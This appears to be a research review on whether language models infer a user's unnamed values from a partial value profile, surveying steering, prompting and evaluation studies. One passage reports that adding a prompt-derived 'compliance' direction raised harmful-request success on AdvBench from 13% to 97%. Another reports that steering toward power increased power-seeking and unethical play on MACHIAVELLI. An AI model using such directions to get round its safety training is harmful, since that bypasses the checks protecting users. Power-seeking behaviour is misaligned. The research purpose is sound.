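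### Finding the gap before filling it

A model could instead identify what the profile lacks and ask about it. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what is missing. It used 300 questions that call for a choice, such as whether to join a band, from the sitcoms *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*. The models saw the preceding dialogue, with names removed, and the respondent's age, gender and relationship to the person asking. They then had to list the missing traits that would most affect the answer, such as whether the respondent is extroverted.

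The researchers compared these lists with lists by human annotators using F1, a score that combines the share of a model's suggestions that match the annotators' traits with the share of the annotators' traits that the model finds. A perfect match scores 1, and the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3-32B found 58% of the annotators' traits, and 41% of its suggestions matched theirs. These results are better than they look, because only 59% of one annotator's traits overlapped with another's.

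GPT-4.1 had some of the lowest F1 scores, but the traits it listed got the highest ratings for how much they would influence the choice, slightly above those in the human lists. GPT-4.1 also gave most of these ratings, so they may reflect a bias towards its own reasoning.

The models' omissions are more worrying for advice. Relationships made up 25% of the traits on the human lists but only 3% to 14% on the models' lists, while every model suggested goals more often than people did. A model with this bias might respond to the would-be founder with questions about what they hope to achieve but none about who depends on their salary.

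Su and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether supplying the missing traits makes a simulated answer more accurate. The relevance scores that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use could help find the gaps in a value profile, since a value that scores 1 for the user's question but has no entry in the profile is worth asking about. In the founder's case, the obvious candidate is security. A direct answer about savings would probably give the model far more information than it could infer from a love of independence.

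## Whether relatedness to the named values predicts the shift

The views predict different patterns in a table with a row for each value that a profile might name, a column for each unnamed value, and a shift in each cell. If the model has a fixed default for unnamed values, every cell is zero. If naming any value has a general side effect, the shifts within each column are about the same. If the model infers unnamed values from the named one, neighbouring values on the value circle rise and opposing values fall.

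A pattern that follows the circle would be evidence against both a fixed default and a general side effect, but not against a learned association between themes.

Value anchoring and the GPT-4o steering test found parts of this pattern in ratings. Researchers have also looked for it inside models by comparing the directions in activation space that represent different values.

### One direction per value

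Abootorabi and colleagues assembled 26,428 items, each with a question, a value, an answer that supports the value and an answer that is neutral about it. Their 20 values are Schwartz's refined 19 plus objectivity (the pursuit of truth and rationality). Nearly all the items come from a collection of arguments that crowd workers had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers for those items.

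The comparison with the value circle has four steps:

1. For each value, a steering method uses a sample of 200 items to find a change in activations that pushes the model toward the supporting answers. The average change is that value's direction.
2. The researchers subtract the average of all 20 directions from each one, which removes whatever the directions have in common.
3. They measure the cosine similarity between the directions for each of the 190 pairs of values.
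4. They compare the results with the similarities that the circle predicts. Neighbours are 18° apart on a circle of 20 values, so two values k steps apart should have a similarity of cos(18° × k). That is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

The main score is a rank correlation between the measured and predicted similarities, where 1 means the pairs are in exactly the predicted order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the scores for Qwen3.5-9B as a base model and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

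| Source of the directions | Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing activations | Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Comparing activations | Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Comparing activations | SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Comparing activations | ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| No steering | Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Optimising the output | BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 |
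| Optimising the output | OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Optimising the output | COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The methods that compare activations start from how the model represents the two kinds of answer. The methods that optimise the output accept any direction that makes the model choose the supporting answer, and their scores are statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the base model, they still raised the share of answers supporting the targeted value by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 points for the other methods. Steering can therefore move a model toward one value without using that value's relations to other values, and a model that follows the named value in a profile may not be using those relations either.

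The evidence for this separation is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The output-optimised methods raised its share of supporting answers by only 6 to 7.5 points, while three of the four activation methods raised it by 17 to 20. The methods that preserve the circle therefore also steer this model much better.

#### How good a match is 0.51?

People don't follow the ideal circle perfectly either, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. In *Value Faces*, the correlation between two values in people's messages fell as the distance between them on the circle grew (rank correlation −0.54). The best method's score of 0.51 is about as strong, although chat messages and activations can only be compared roughly.

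Abootorabi and colleagues report a probability of less than one in ten trillion of getting the 0.51 by chance. This overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when each value appears in 19 of them. Their repeat tests are more convincing, with results of 0.45 for a fresh sample of items and 0.44 when a model had paraphrased every question and answer.

Overlap between the labels is a bigger concern. The argument collection contains 9,324 arguments but supplied 25,517 items, so each argument appears under at least 2.7 values on average. If many arguments for security also express conformity, the directions for the two values will be similar because they come from similar texts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a sample in which about half of the items had only one label, the best method's score fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the score for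 raw activations fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The directions still partly reproduce the circle, but they might do so less well in a sample of only single-label items.

The lower scores after instruction tuning matter more for advice, since people consult instruction-tuned models. Only one model appears in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Larger models seem to score higher. With contrastive activation addition, the score for Qwen3.5 base models rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. But the researchers report two scores for this method on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 in one comparison and 0.50 in another, so modest differences between models may not be meaningful.

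Abootorabi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Kang and colleagues had models answer questionnaires in different roles and worked out which values influence which others. The resulting networks differed from the human ones. A model can therefore place values in roughly the human order and still link them differently from people when it answers.

### What steering one value does to the others

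The similarity of two directions doesn't show what happens when someone uses one of them. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by steering a model toward each value in turn and measuring its choices on the other 19. This produces a 20-by-20 table, with 380 cells for pairs of different values. Each cell contains

T[b, b′] = accuracy on b′ while steering toward b − accuracy on b′ without steering

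where accuracy is how often the model chooses the supporting answer over the neutral one. Both answers are given in advance, so the model writes nothing.

Steering toward some values raises many others, and some values rise easily whichever value is targeted. To isolate the effect of relatedness, the researchers subtract the average of each row and each column. This is sensible, but it removes the shift that a general side effect of steering would cause. It also changes what a negative number means, as a small invented example shows.

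| Steering toward | Stimulation, raw | Security, raw | Stimulation, corrected | Security, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +5 | +3 | +2 | −2 |
| Tradition | +1 | +7 | −2 | +2 |

Here the correction subtracts the row and column averages, then adds back the overall average of 4, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. Steering toward self-direction raises security by 3 points, but the corrected figure is −2 because the averages predict a rise of 5. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering toward one value suppresses opposing ones, but their corrected scores show only that opposing values did worse than the averages predicted. Those values may have risen, but by less than predicted.

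The researchers then score the corrected table in three ways:

- Continuous transfer multiplies each cell by cos(18° × k), where k is the number of steps between the two values, and averages the results. It is high when large rises occur among neighbours and large falls among opposites.
- Hierarchical transfer is a rank correlation between the cells and how closely Schwartz's theory groups the two values, from the same family to opposing groups.
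- Monotonic decay averages the cells at each of the ten distances and checks whether the averages fall as the distance grows. A score of 1 means that they fall at every step.

On continuous and hierarchical transfer, the activation methods generally scored well and the output-optimised methods scored near zero. On monotonic decay, the activation methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 for Llama. The output-optimised methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 for Qwen and below zero for Llama, where their effects tended to be larger on distant values than on close ones.

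This is good evidence that relatedness can influence a model's choices, at least when researchers steer with directions taken from its own activations. It is weaker evidence about particular values. The researchers kept a tenth of each sample for testing, or about 20 questions per value, so one changed answer moves a cell by about 5 percentage points. Averages over many pairs are much steadier, but a single cell can't reliably show whether steering toward self-direction lowers security.

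Monotonic decay, like the questionnaire maps, reflects the order of the effects, not their size. The overlapping labels could affect this test too, since a question about conformity may use an argument that also supports security. The checks with other samples covered only the directions.

Abootorabi and colleagues also asked which methods transfer best. Across 14 method-model combinations, continuous transfer correlated at 0.84 with how well the directions matched the circle and at 0.78 with how well the method steered its target. With so few combinations, the difference is too small to show that the match with the circle predicts transfer better.

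Both models in the transfer test were base models. The drop in scores after instruction tuning suggests the pattern might be weaker in an assistant, but the experiment didn't include one.

### What a prompt adds

A profile reaches the model as text in a prompt, which may change activations differently from a direction that researchers add by hand. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, using instruction-tuned models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

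They took 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer them without a system prompt and again with one that named and defined a value. One of their prompt templates is almost a partial profile, with the heading "Your Profile" followed by a sentence such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini then classified each answer by whether it expressed the target value.

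The researchers computed a steering direction for every value from each set of answers. The unprompted answers give the intrinsic direction, which reflects what the model learned in training, and the prompted answers give the prompted direction. The researchers split each pair into a shared axis, which best captures what the two directions have in common, and a difference axis perpendicular to it.

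The value circle appears in the shared part. A two-dimensional map of Qwen2.5-7B's ten shared axes kept 72.5% of the variation and grouped the values much as Schwartz does. The map fit the four higher-order groups with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would be perfect, and fit all ten values better than chance. The same analysis of the difference axes found no circle.

This result means that a partial profile naming stimulation activates a representation close to self-direction and far from conformity, so the model has the information it needs to adjust those values too. But the prompt also adds something that carries no information about how values are related.

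#### A change that every prompt has in common

Han and colleagues isolated what prompting adds by subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Their common direction accounted for 48% to 68% of the variation among them. Prompting a model with any of the ten values therefore causes partly the same internal change.

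The researchers suspected that this common direction makes a model more willing to follow instructions, and they tested this idea using harmful requests with a prompt that encouraged compliance. Adding the common direction raised the success rate of these attacks on the AdvBench test from 13% to 97% for Llama and from 27% to 89% for Qwen2.5-7B. It also helped the models follow harmless instructions unrelated to values, such as using the right grammatical gender in a translation.

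The common direction could produce a general side effect, but this is a guess because Han and colleagues did not measure how that direction affects unnamed values. Direct steering may also push activations much further than an ordinary prompt does.

To test how much a prompt depends on what it shares with the intrinsic direction, the researchers removed the prompted direction's component along the intrinsic direction and steered with the remainder. In free-form answers to a values questionnaire, the full prompted direction raised the target value by 1.04 points on a ten-point scale, averaged over five languages. The remainder still raised it by 0.52.

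The remainder isn't the same as the difference axis, so we can't be sure that it lacks the circle. Still, a prompt seems able to raise the named value partly without using the model's usual way of expressing it. If so, the named value could rise a good deal while its neighbours rise only slightly, which is close to what we would expect under the default view.

#### Words that neighbouring values share

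Han and colleagues also listed the words that each direction makes more likely. The prompted direction for universalism raises the probability of "compassion", "kindness" and "caring", which are also among the top words for the neighbouring value, benevolence. A model told to value universalism may therefore use the vocabulary of benevolence without inferring that the user cares about their family. LLM judges can confuse adjacent values, which makes such an overlap even harder to interpret.

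Opposing values give clearer evidence because they share fewer words. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that tracks whether a player seeks power or acts unethically. Steering toward power increased both behaviours, and steering toward benevolence reduced both. The circle predicts the fall in power-seeking, because power is opposite benevolence. But we would also expect that fall if the benevolence direction simply makes the model better behaved. Steering toward tradition or hedonism would be a useful comparison, since neither is a synonym for good behaviour.

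### When a situation sets values against each other

The transfer test and the value maps don't involve hard choices, but requests for advice often do. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They wrote scenarios for 12 pairs of opposing values and expanded the scenarios into 1,440 questions. GPT-4o used a six-point scale to score how strongly each response expressed a given value. The researchers then centred the scores, so the shifts below are relative.

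They compared these responses with the models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire. If related values always moved together, neighbours should have shifted in the same direction. Two pairs of neighbours did the opposite:

- Conformity fell by 0.99 points on average, while tradition rose by 0.78.
- Universalism fell by 0.53 points, while benevolence rose by 0.64.

The wording of the scenarios might explain this, because each pair of values had only three basic scenarios. A sympathetic story about a family custom, for example, could raise tradition more than a story about office rules would raise conformity. The choice of opposing values can't explain it, because conformity and tradition were each paired with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and universalism and benevolence were each paired with power and achievement.

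The shifts under time pressure fit the circle less consistently. When the researchers demanded an immediate and binding choice, security rose by 0.58 points and conformity by 0.33, while hedonism fell by 0.47 and stimulation by 0.32. These shifts fit the circle, since security and conformity are on the side opposite stimulation. But tradition, which belongs with security and conformity, fell by 0.54.

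None of these prompts named a value as important to a user, so they don't test inference from a profile. But they show that values linked in a questionnaire can diverge in a particular situation. If the founder's question leads the model to discuss family customs and office rules very differently, that difference could hide a small shift caused by the profile.

#### Arguing for the other side

Zhang and colleagues also had the models argue from assigned points of view. In a dispute over mass surveillance, for example, a model might speak as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. The researchers measured how strongly the model expressed a value when it took that value's side, when it had no assigned side and when it took the opposing side. The scores decreased in that order for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value.

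When the model argued for the opposing side, the average centred score was negative for nine of the ten values. Although this is consistent with the predicted fall in opposing values, the scenario itself creates most of the conflict. A person who argues against surveillance has to argue against some security measures, whatever they think of security in general. The founder's question creates less conflict, because a model can praise independence and still recommend six months of savings.

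Security was the exception, as its score stayed above the model's average even when the model argued for the other side. It also had the smallest gap between the two sides, 1.58 points compared with 3.20 for power. If a persona that opposes security barely lowers its score, a profile that only names self-direction may have little effect on it. A test that used security as its only opposing value could therefore miss inference that would appear in other values.

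Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose whole worldview follows one supreme principle. The named value became the top priority in all 20 cases, even when it was hedonism or power, which the models normally rank near the bottom. They report only the named value's rank, but ranking it requires scores for the other nine values, so they may already have the data to show whether neighbouring values rose with it. The instruction is more extreme than a real profile, since a person who greatly values self-direction usually has other priorities too.

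### From internal geometry to written advice

If values form a circle in a model's activation space, the model represents how they are related, but naming one value may not make it use those relations when it writes. For example, a bilingual model represents the links between English words and their French translations but doesn't switch to French whenever someone mentions Paris.

Predicting a model's advice from the geometry requires three further steps. The prompt has to activate the part of the representation that contains the circle, that activation has to affect the other values, and the effect has to appear in the text. Han and colleagues' finding that prompted and intrinsic expression share this part of the representation supports the first step. The transfer test supports the second, but it added directions to base models and used ready-made answers. Testing the third would require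 free text written from a prompt that names one value, with each unnamed value scored separately.

Several studies have generated texts that could show whether unnamed values shift, but scored only the named value. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 dialogues with a short response that fitted a named value, for each of the ten Schwartz values. They used a classifier to check whether the named value appeared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.57 with an ordinary prompt to 0.83 with the value prompt. The score rose most for self-direction, from 0.39 to 0.85, and least for conformity, from 0.44 to 0.54.

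Running the classifier on the other nine values would turn these responses into a table of shifts. But the model is old and the classifier is imprecise. When it had to choose between support, opposition and neutrality on test data, it was right about security only 51% of the time. It would probably miss shifts as small as those the human data predict.

The answers that Han and colleagues collected are a better starting point. They respond to real questions, and models answered the same question both with no profile and with a single named value. The judge prompts cover only the target value, but a judge could rate all ten. Researchers would then have the full table described at the start of this section, for text that models wrote. They should report the column averages as well as the corrected cells, because those averages would show how much of each shift occurs regardless of which value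 the prompt names.

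## Whether naming more values helps

A profile that names only self-direction gives a model little basis for judging how much a would-be founder cares about security or family. Naming more values gives the model more evidence about the unnamed ones and leaves fewer to infer. But it also gives the model more instructions to fit into one answer, so each named value may get less weight.

Most of the benefit of a longer profile should come from the values it states, because inference adds little. On the earlier error scale, where ignorance of one value counts as 1, an empty profile has a total error of 10 across Schwartz's ten values. Naming self-direction removes 1, and perfect inference from it to the other nine removes only another 0.18 to 0.30. This estimate uses the average correlations from *Value Faces* and assumes that values three or four steps apart correlate between 0.09 and −0.17.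 When a longer profile leads to better-fitting advice, the first explanation to consider is that the model is following the extra entries.

Naming more values also soon adds little information about the unnamed ones. By the earlier two-value calculation, a value's two neighbours together explain about 12% of its variance, and all nine other values explain only about 15%. Which values a profile names therefore matters more than how many it names. To infer how much the founder values security, the model would probably learn more from an entry for conformity, which is next to security on the circle, than from an entry for hedonism.

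In tests with real people, models often got a person's values or survey answers wrong even with a lot of evidence. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model rated people on 19 values based on their casual conversations. On a six-point scale, its ratings matched people's own survey ratings exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. It was at a disadvantage on values that had never come up. When Wang and colleagues hid one of 13 survey topics, a model given the other 12 matched only 57.4% of the hidden answers.

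### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary how many values the profile names and how closely they relate to a value it leaves out, then score the model's free-text responses for that value. No published study appears to have done this.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3 and Qwen-3 base models on one value at a time, with 5,000 synthetic examples per value, and ran further experiments with several values. But fine-tuning changes the model, so these experiments can't show what an unchanged model would infer from a longer profile. Some of the values, such as "non-condescending engagement", also describe how an assistant should behave rather than what a user cares about.

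Existing prompt studies cover parts of the test. One compares naming a few values with giving a complete profile, and another names two values and scores a third.

### Two values against nineteen

Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired conflicting values from different higher-order groups and had a language model write first-person dilemmas that end with an open request for advice. This produced 1,501 scenarios covering 132 pairs of values. In one, someone has won a six-month residency to make a series about street vendors, but three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on them at home.

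The main test paired each of 132 scenarios with each of 152 profiles, giving 20,064 answers per condition. The longer prompt defined all 19 values and sorted them into five bands, from "strongly prioritize" to "much lower priority". The short prompt listed only two target values, chosen by multiplying importance by relevance, and up to two relevant values to play down.

GPT-4o-mini rated each answer on all 19 values. The alignment scores use only the values relevant to the scenario, and compare the ratings with the user's questionnaire scores in three ways:

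- Rank correlation is 1 if the answer expresses the values in the user's order of importance, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence also reflects how far apart the values are. It turns each set of scores into shares that add up to 1, then measures the gap between the two sets, so lower is better.
- Top-k overlap takes the user's k most important values and the k that the answer expresses most strongly. It divides the number of values on both lists by the number on either.

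If p and q are the user's and the answer's shares for a value, and m is the average of the two, the divergence is

JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The first two measures can disagree. An answer rated 6, 4 and 2 on three values has the same rank order as one rated 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0, but in the second, the values are almost equally important.

The table gives all three measures for the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, but only the rank correlation for two others. The methods in the last two rows also use activation steering or a small trained add-on for each target value.

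| What the model received | Llama: rank correlation | Llama: divergence | Llama: top-two overlap | Qwen3-8B: rank correlation | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.13 | 0.176 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 0.172 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 0.152 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Short prompt | 0.37 | 0.141 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
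| Short prompt and activation steering | 0.48 | 0.133 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Not tested |
| Short prompt and trained add-on | 0.52 | 0.126 | 0.61 | 0.59 | Not tested |

The short prompt performed better than the full profile in all three models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that selecting the values relevant to a question matters more than how much information the model is given about the user.

A model given at most four values matched the user's priorities better than one given all 19. The scores include unnamed values, so they test inference indirectly, but they don't establish it, because the model could have achieved them from the named values alone.

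Suppose six values are equally relevant to a scenario. A model that puts the user's top two first and treats the other four alike would have a rank correlation of 0.83 with the user's order. If it also put the bottom two last, the correlation would rise to 0.96. Llama's score of 0.37 is far below both figures, so the model could have reached it without adjusting the unnamed values.

#### The values to play down

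A further test, on half as many answers, supports this explanation. The short prompt scored 0.363, but only 0.295 without the values to play down, almost the same as the full profile's 0.292. Without those values, its divergence was also slightly worse than the full profile's (0.155 against 0.152). The comparison is approximate because the two sets of answers differ, but the short prompt's advantage seems to come from naming the low-ranked values as well as the high-ranked ones.

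Naming up to four values improved the scores over naming two, but naming all 19 did about as well as naming two. If the model had correctly inferred which relevant values the user ranks low, naming them should have added little.

The short and full prompts differ in more than length. The short prompt describes the person as someone who "STRONGLY values" both targets, even if the user ranks them only slightly above average, while the full profile would list such values as "near average". The short prompt also relies on a separate program to identify beforehand which values matter for the question. A fairer test of length would use the same wording and the same information about relevance in both prompts.

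The choice of users also makes inference harder. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected eight profiles for each top-ranked value, choosing profiles that were as different from one another as possible. This gives good coverage, but it probably includes more unusual combinations of values than a random sample would. A model that inferred unspecified values from the typical human pattern would be wrong about more of these users.

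### What readers noticed

Human ratings are one way to check whether the expression of the unnamed values changed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people each rate ten answers, half written without a profile and half with the short prompt. Participants rated how strongly each answer expressed three values relevant to the scenario and three irrelevant ones.

| Values rated, from 1 to 6 | No profile | Short prompt | p-value |
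|---|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | 0.031 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

Readers saw a small rise in the target values and none in the other values. This fits the default view and counts against a large side effect that makes the answer express everything more strongly. It also does not support Poole and Jahanbakhsh's assumption, which underlies the method, that steering an answer toward a value will also move it toward neighbouring values and away from opposing ones.

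However, the averages could hide changes in unnamed values, because a rise in neighbouring values would offset a fall in opposing ones. The "other relevant" category may also include values that the prompt did name, with instructions to play them down. To test whether the model infers unnamed values, we would need to average the unnamed neighbouring values and the unnamed opposing values separately.

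The study was also too small to detect the expected shifts in unnamed neighbours. If a target rises by 0.19 and an unnamed neighbour correlates with it at 0.26, the neighbour should rise by about 0.05. That is about a quarter of the rise in the targets, which was itself only just distinguishable from chance.

The automatic ratings are much better suited to the question. They cover all 19 values in every answer, and each profile belongs to a real person whose unnamed values the researchers know. The researchers could score only the unnamed values and check whether answers given with a profile still match that person's priorities more closely than answers given without one. The terms of consent prevent them from releasing the raw profiles, so outsiders can't easily run this check.

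#### A dependable person takes the residency

The residency scenario shows what a user could lose when a profile omits a value. This user strongly prioritises achievement, self-direction and control over resources, and moderately prioritises dependability. The short prompt listed achievement and self-direction as targets.

Without a profile, the model advised staying home. With the short prompt, it favoured the residency and said arrangements seemed to be in place for the people who needed help. In the scenario, however, others could step in only after a scramble, and some small harms might still occur.

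A model that inferred values from the circle would also play down dependability here, because achievement is opposite benevolence. That inference would be wrong for this user, who ranks dependability above their own average. We can't tell from the advice whether the model made that inference or just argued for the two values it was given. In either case, including dependability in the profile could have led the model to give the neighbours more weight.

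### When a long profile gets in the way

The full profile included dependability, but it led to advice with a different error. According to the advice, staying home would prioritise "face-to-face relationships", a lower priority for the user. The model seems to have misread "face", the value that concerns public image, even though the prompt defined it. A long profile gives a model more chances to make such mistakes.

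Broader results also suggest that a model uses each entry less effectively when the profile is long. For Qwen3-8B, the average rating for logical quality fell from 4.07 out of 5 without a profile to 3.49 with the short prompt and 2.90 with the full one. The judge may give lower ratings to advice that reflects certain values, but both prompts cover the same users, so that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the short and full prompts.

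The full profile often lowered scores most for users whose priorities run against the model's defaults. Among people whose top value was dominance, Qwen3-8B scored 0.17 with the full profile and 0.45 with the short prompt. Among those whose top value was caring, it scored 0.47 and 0.55. The model may rely more on its defaults when given the full profile, and those defaults suit caring users better. The gap between the groups was smaller in Gemini, where the short prompt raised scores by 0.19 for dominance and 0.12 for caring.

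Poole and Jahanbakhsh probably made this worse by asking for a clear recommendation in two to four sentences, which leaves no room to discuss most of the 19 values. Models might make better use of a full profile in a longer reply.

A model's attention to a stated value can also weaken over a conversation. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told two models at the start of a conversation to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. The effect gradually faded toward neutral. The test lengthened the conversation, not the profile, but in a real chat both would compete for the model's attention with a value the user named at the start.

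### Combining values at different strengths

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models can follow the strength a profile gives each value. They prompted ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, to answer as a person who strongly values (+2), weakly values (+1), weakly rejects (−1) or strongly rejects (−2) something. They measured how far each answer, at most 100 words long, shifted from the model's answer without a profile.

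Their evaluator avoids asking a judge for a score directly, because different models give very different scores to the same text. It works in two stages:

1. For each of 32 values, models compare pairs from a pool of 10,000 texts and choose the one that supports the value more. A statistical model turns these choices into a score from −10 to 10 for each text.
2. To score a new answer, a judge ranks it among five of these texts, chosen to cover the scale. It does this three times with different texts, and the evaluator finds the score that best fits the rankings.

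In the first stage, if two texts have underlying strengths a and b, the chance that a model ranks the first one higher is

P(first above second) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Ranking reduced how often judges disagreed about whether a text supports or opposes a value, from 48% of items to 29%, which is still high. Each value also has its own scale, so a 5 on security doesn't mean the same strength as a 5 on power.

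#### Pairs of named values

When Kim and colleagues named two similar values, such as self-direction and stimulation, the effects were roughly additive. When they set one to +2 and the other to +1, the answers shifted more on the value set to +2, whichever it was.

Opposing values interfered with each other. When a model was told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one fell sharply while the other fell less or even rose slightly. The models may infer that someone who rejects one of these values embraces the other. In people, this link is weak. Given the average correlation between opposing values, about 22% of people would be below average on both, compared with 25% if the values were unrelated.

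#### Five named values

Profiles with five values assigned them settings of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in different arrangements. The value set to +2 largely determined the result, and negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. When universalism was set to +2 and its neighbour benevolence to −2, benevolence moved toward neutral. With universalism at +2, conformity could fall even when it had a positive setting.

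These results suggest that a strong value can influence related values even when the profile gives contrary instructions for them. This goes beyond inferring unspecified values, because the profile already specifies the related ones. Safety training may explain part of this effect, since models refused most often when asked to reject a value strongly, but refusals can't easily explain the fall in conformity.

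For the founder, adding "security matters somewhat" to "self-direction matters greatly" might therefore change the advice less than expected, because the stronger entry could still dominate.

The reported results for five-value profiles cover only the five targets, so they don't show what happened to unnamed values. Those would be worth measuring because they can bear on the questions asked. In one published example, the profile lists pleasure as strongly valued, achievement and power as weakly valued, independence as weakly rejected and excitement as strongly rejected. The question is whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. That choice involves benevolence and universalism, which aren't in the profile.

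All six models in the example kept the luxury. Pleasure alone favours that choice, so they didn't need to infer anything about benevolence. But Qwen3-32B added that stability mattered to it, although the profile didn't name security. It may have inferred this from the rejection of excitement, as the circle would predict. The same five values also left room for quite different attitudes to other people. gpt-oss-20b offered to find a smaller way to help, while Gemma 3 dismissed "some abstract charitable cause".

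### An unnamed value between two named ones

Kim and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment in one small test. They named two values, measured a third, unnamed value in the model's free text, and compared the result with what they got by naming the third value directly.

Two of their four combinations don't test inference, because the named values were parts of the value being scored. They steered benevolence through caring and dependability, and conformity through its two components. The other two name the neighbours on either side of an unnamed value. Face lies between power and security, and humility between conformity and benevolence.

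| Named values | Unnamed value | Score with negative targets | Score with positive targets | Difference | Difference when naming the value directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and security | Face | 3.9 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Conformity and benevolence | Humility | 4.0 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Kim and colleagues don't report scores without a profile here, but comparing positive and negative targets makes that baseline unnecessary. Both unnamed values moved in the direction the circle predicts, which a fixed default couldn't produce.

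The sizes of the shifts are more mixed. In the earlier calculation, two neighbours at +2 predicted a score of +0.95 for the value between them, or 48% of the shift from naming that value at +2. Humility moved 45% as far as it did when named directly, close to the prediction. Face moved 148% as far, about three times the prediction, but this is partly because the models barely lowered face when told directly to reject it.

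The human prediction is also rough because it uses average correlations for the ten original values, while face and humility belong to the refined set. Correlations within the refined set could be higher because its values are closer together.

Side effects could produce the same pattern. A model that rejects both conformity and benevolence may simply write like an unpleasant person, and a judge would probably find little humility in the result. The descriptions of the three values may also overlap enough for a judge to count the same sentence toward more than one. Naming an unrelated pair at the same strengths would show how much of the change in humility depends on the named values being its neighbours.

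The test also has no condition that names only one of the neighbours, so it can't show whether the second named value improved the estimate, as the human data would lead us to expect, or whether power alone would have raised face as much.

### Telling similar people apart

A longer profile might matter more for some users than for others. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, removed some of the content from descriptions of five fictional people. DeepSeek-V3 then filled in a 120-item personality questionnaire about 300 times for each shortened and each full description.

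The researchers mixed the results for two people at a time and used a clustering program to sort them without labels showing whose they were. They scored the sorting with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one.

| Pair of fictional people | Short descriptions | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
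| 4 and 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Short descriptions were enough to separate every pair except the one whose average personalities were closest, so four of the five. Adding detail moved that pair's averages only a little further apart, from 2.0 to 2.6 on the researchers' scale, but the answers for each person became more consistent and overlapped much less. The index for all five people together rose from 0.73 to 0.98.

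The study's questionnaire measures the "Big Five" personality traits, so it doesn't test value inference. This comparison also covers only five people and two levels of detail in one model. The people are fictional and have no true answers, so giving them distinct personalities doesn't show that those personalities are accurate. For example, a model could separate engineers from nurses perfectly by giving each occupation one stereotyped personality. Bai and colleagues also base the "scaling law" in their title on larger simulated populations, in which they compared how personality varies with age against the pattern in real people. Those profiles differed in source and writing style as well as in detail, so they don't isolate the effect of a longer profile.

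The result for the closest pair still helps in deciding what to add to a profile. A single entry for self-direction may be enough to distinguish the founder from someone who values tradition, but it can't distinguish two founders who value independence equally when only one would risk the family's savings. For them, an entry for security helps more than several entries on which they agree.

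## Whether the scores measure value inference

Researchers who study partial profiles have to measure value inference indirectly, through questionnaire answers, choices between options or judges' ratings, and any of these can change for other reasons. A score can also miss inference, for example when a model infers that a would-be founder likes novelty but leaves that out of its advice.

### Questionnaires that reveal what they measure

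Most of the evidence for the inference view comes from questionnaires whose items come close to naming the value they measure. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested how much this matters. They gave eight open models a 40-item and a 21-item values questionnaire, then measured the same ten values with the realistic queries and replies from *Value Portrait*. Instead of asking the models to rate the replies, they calculated how likely each model was to write them:

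score(v) = average of log P(reply | query) over the replies linked to v

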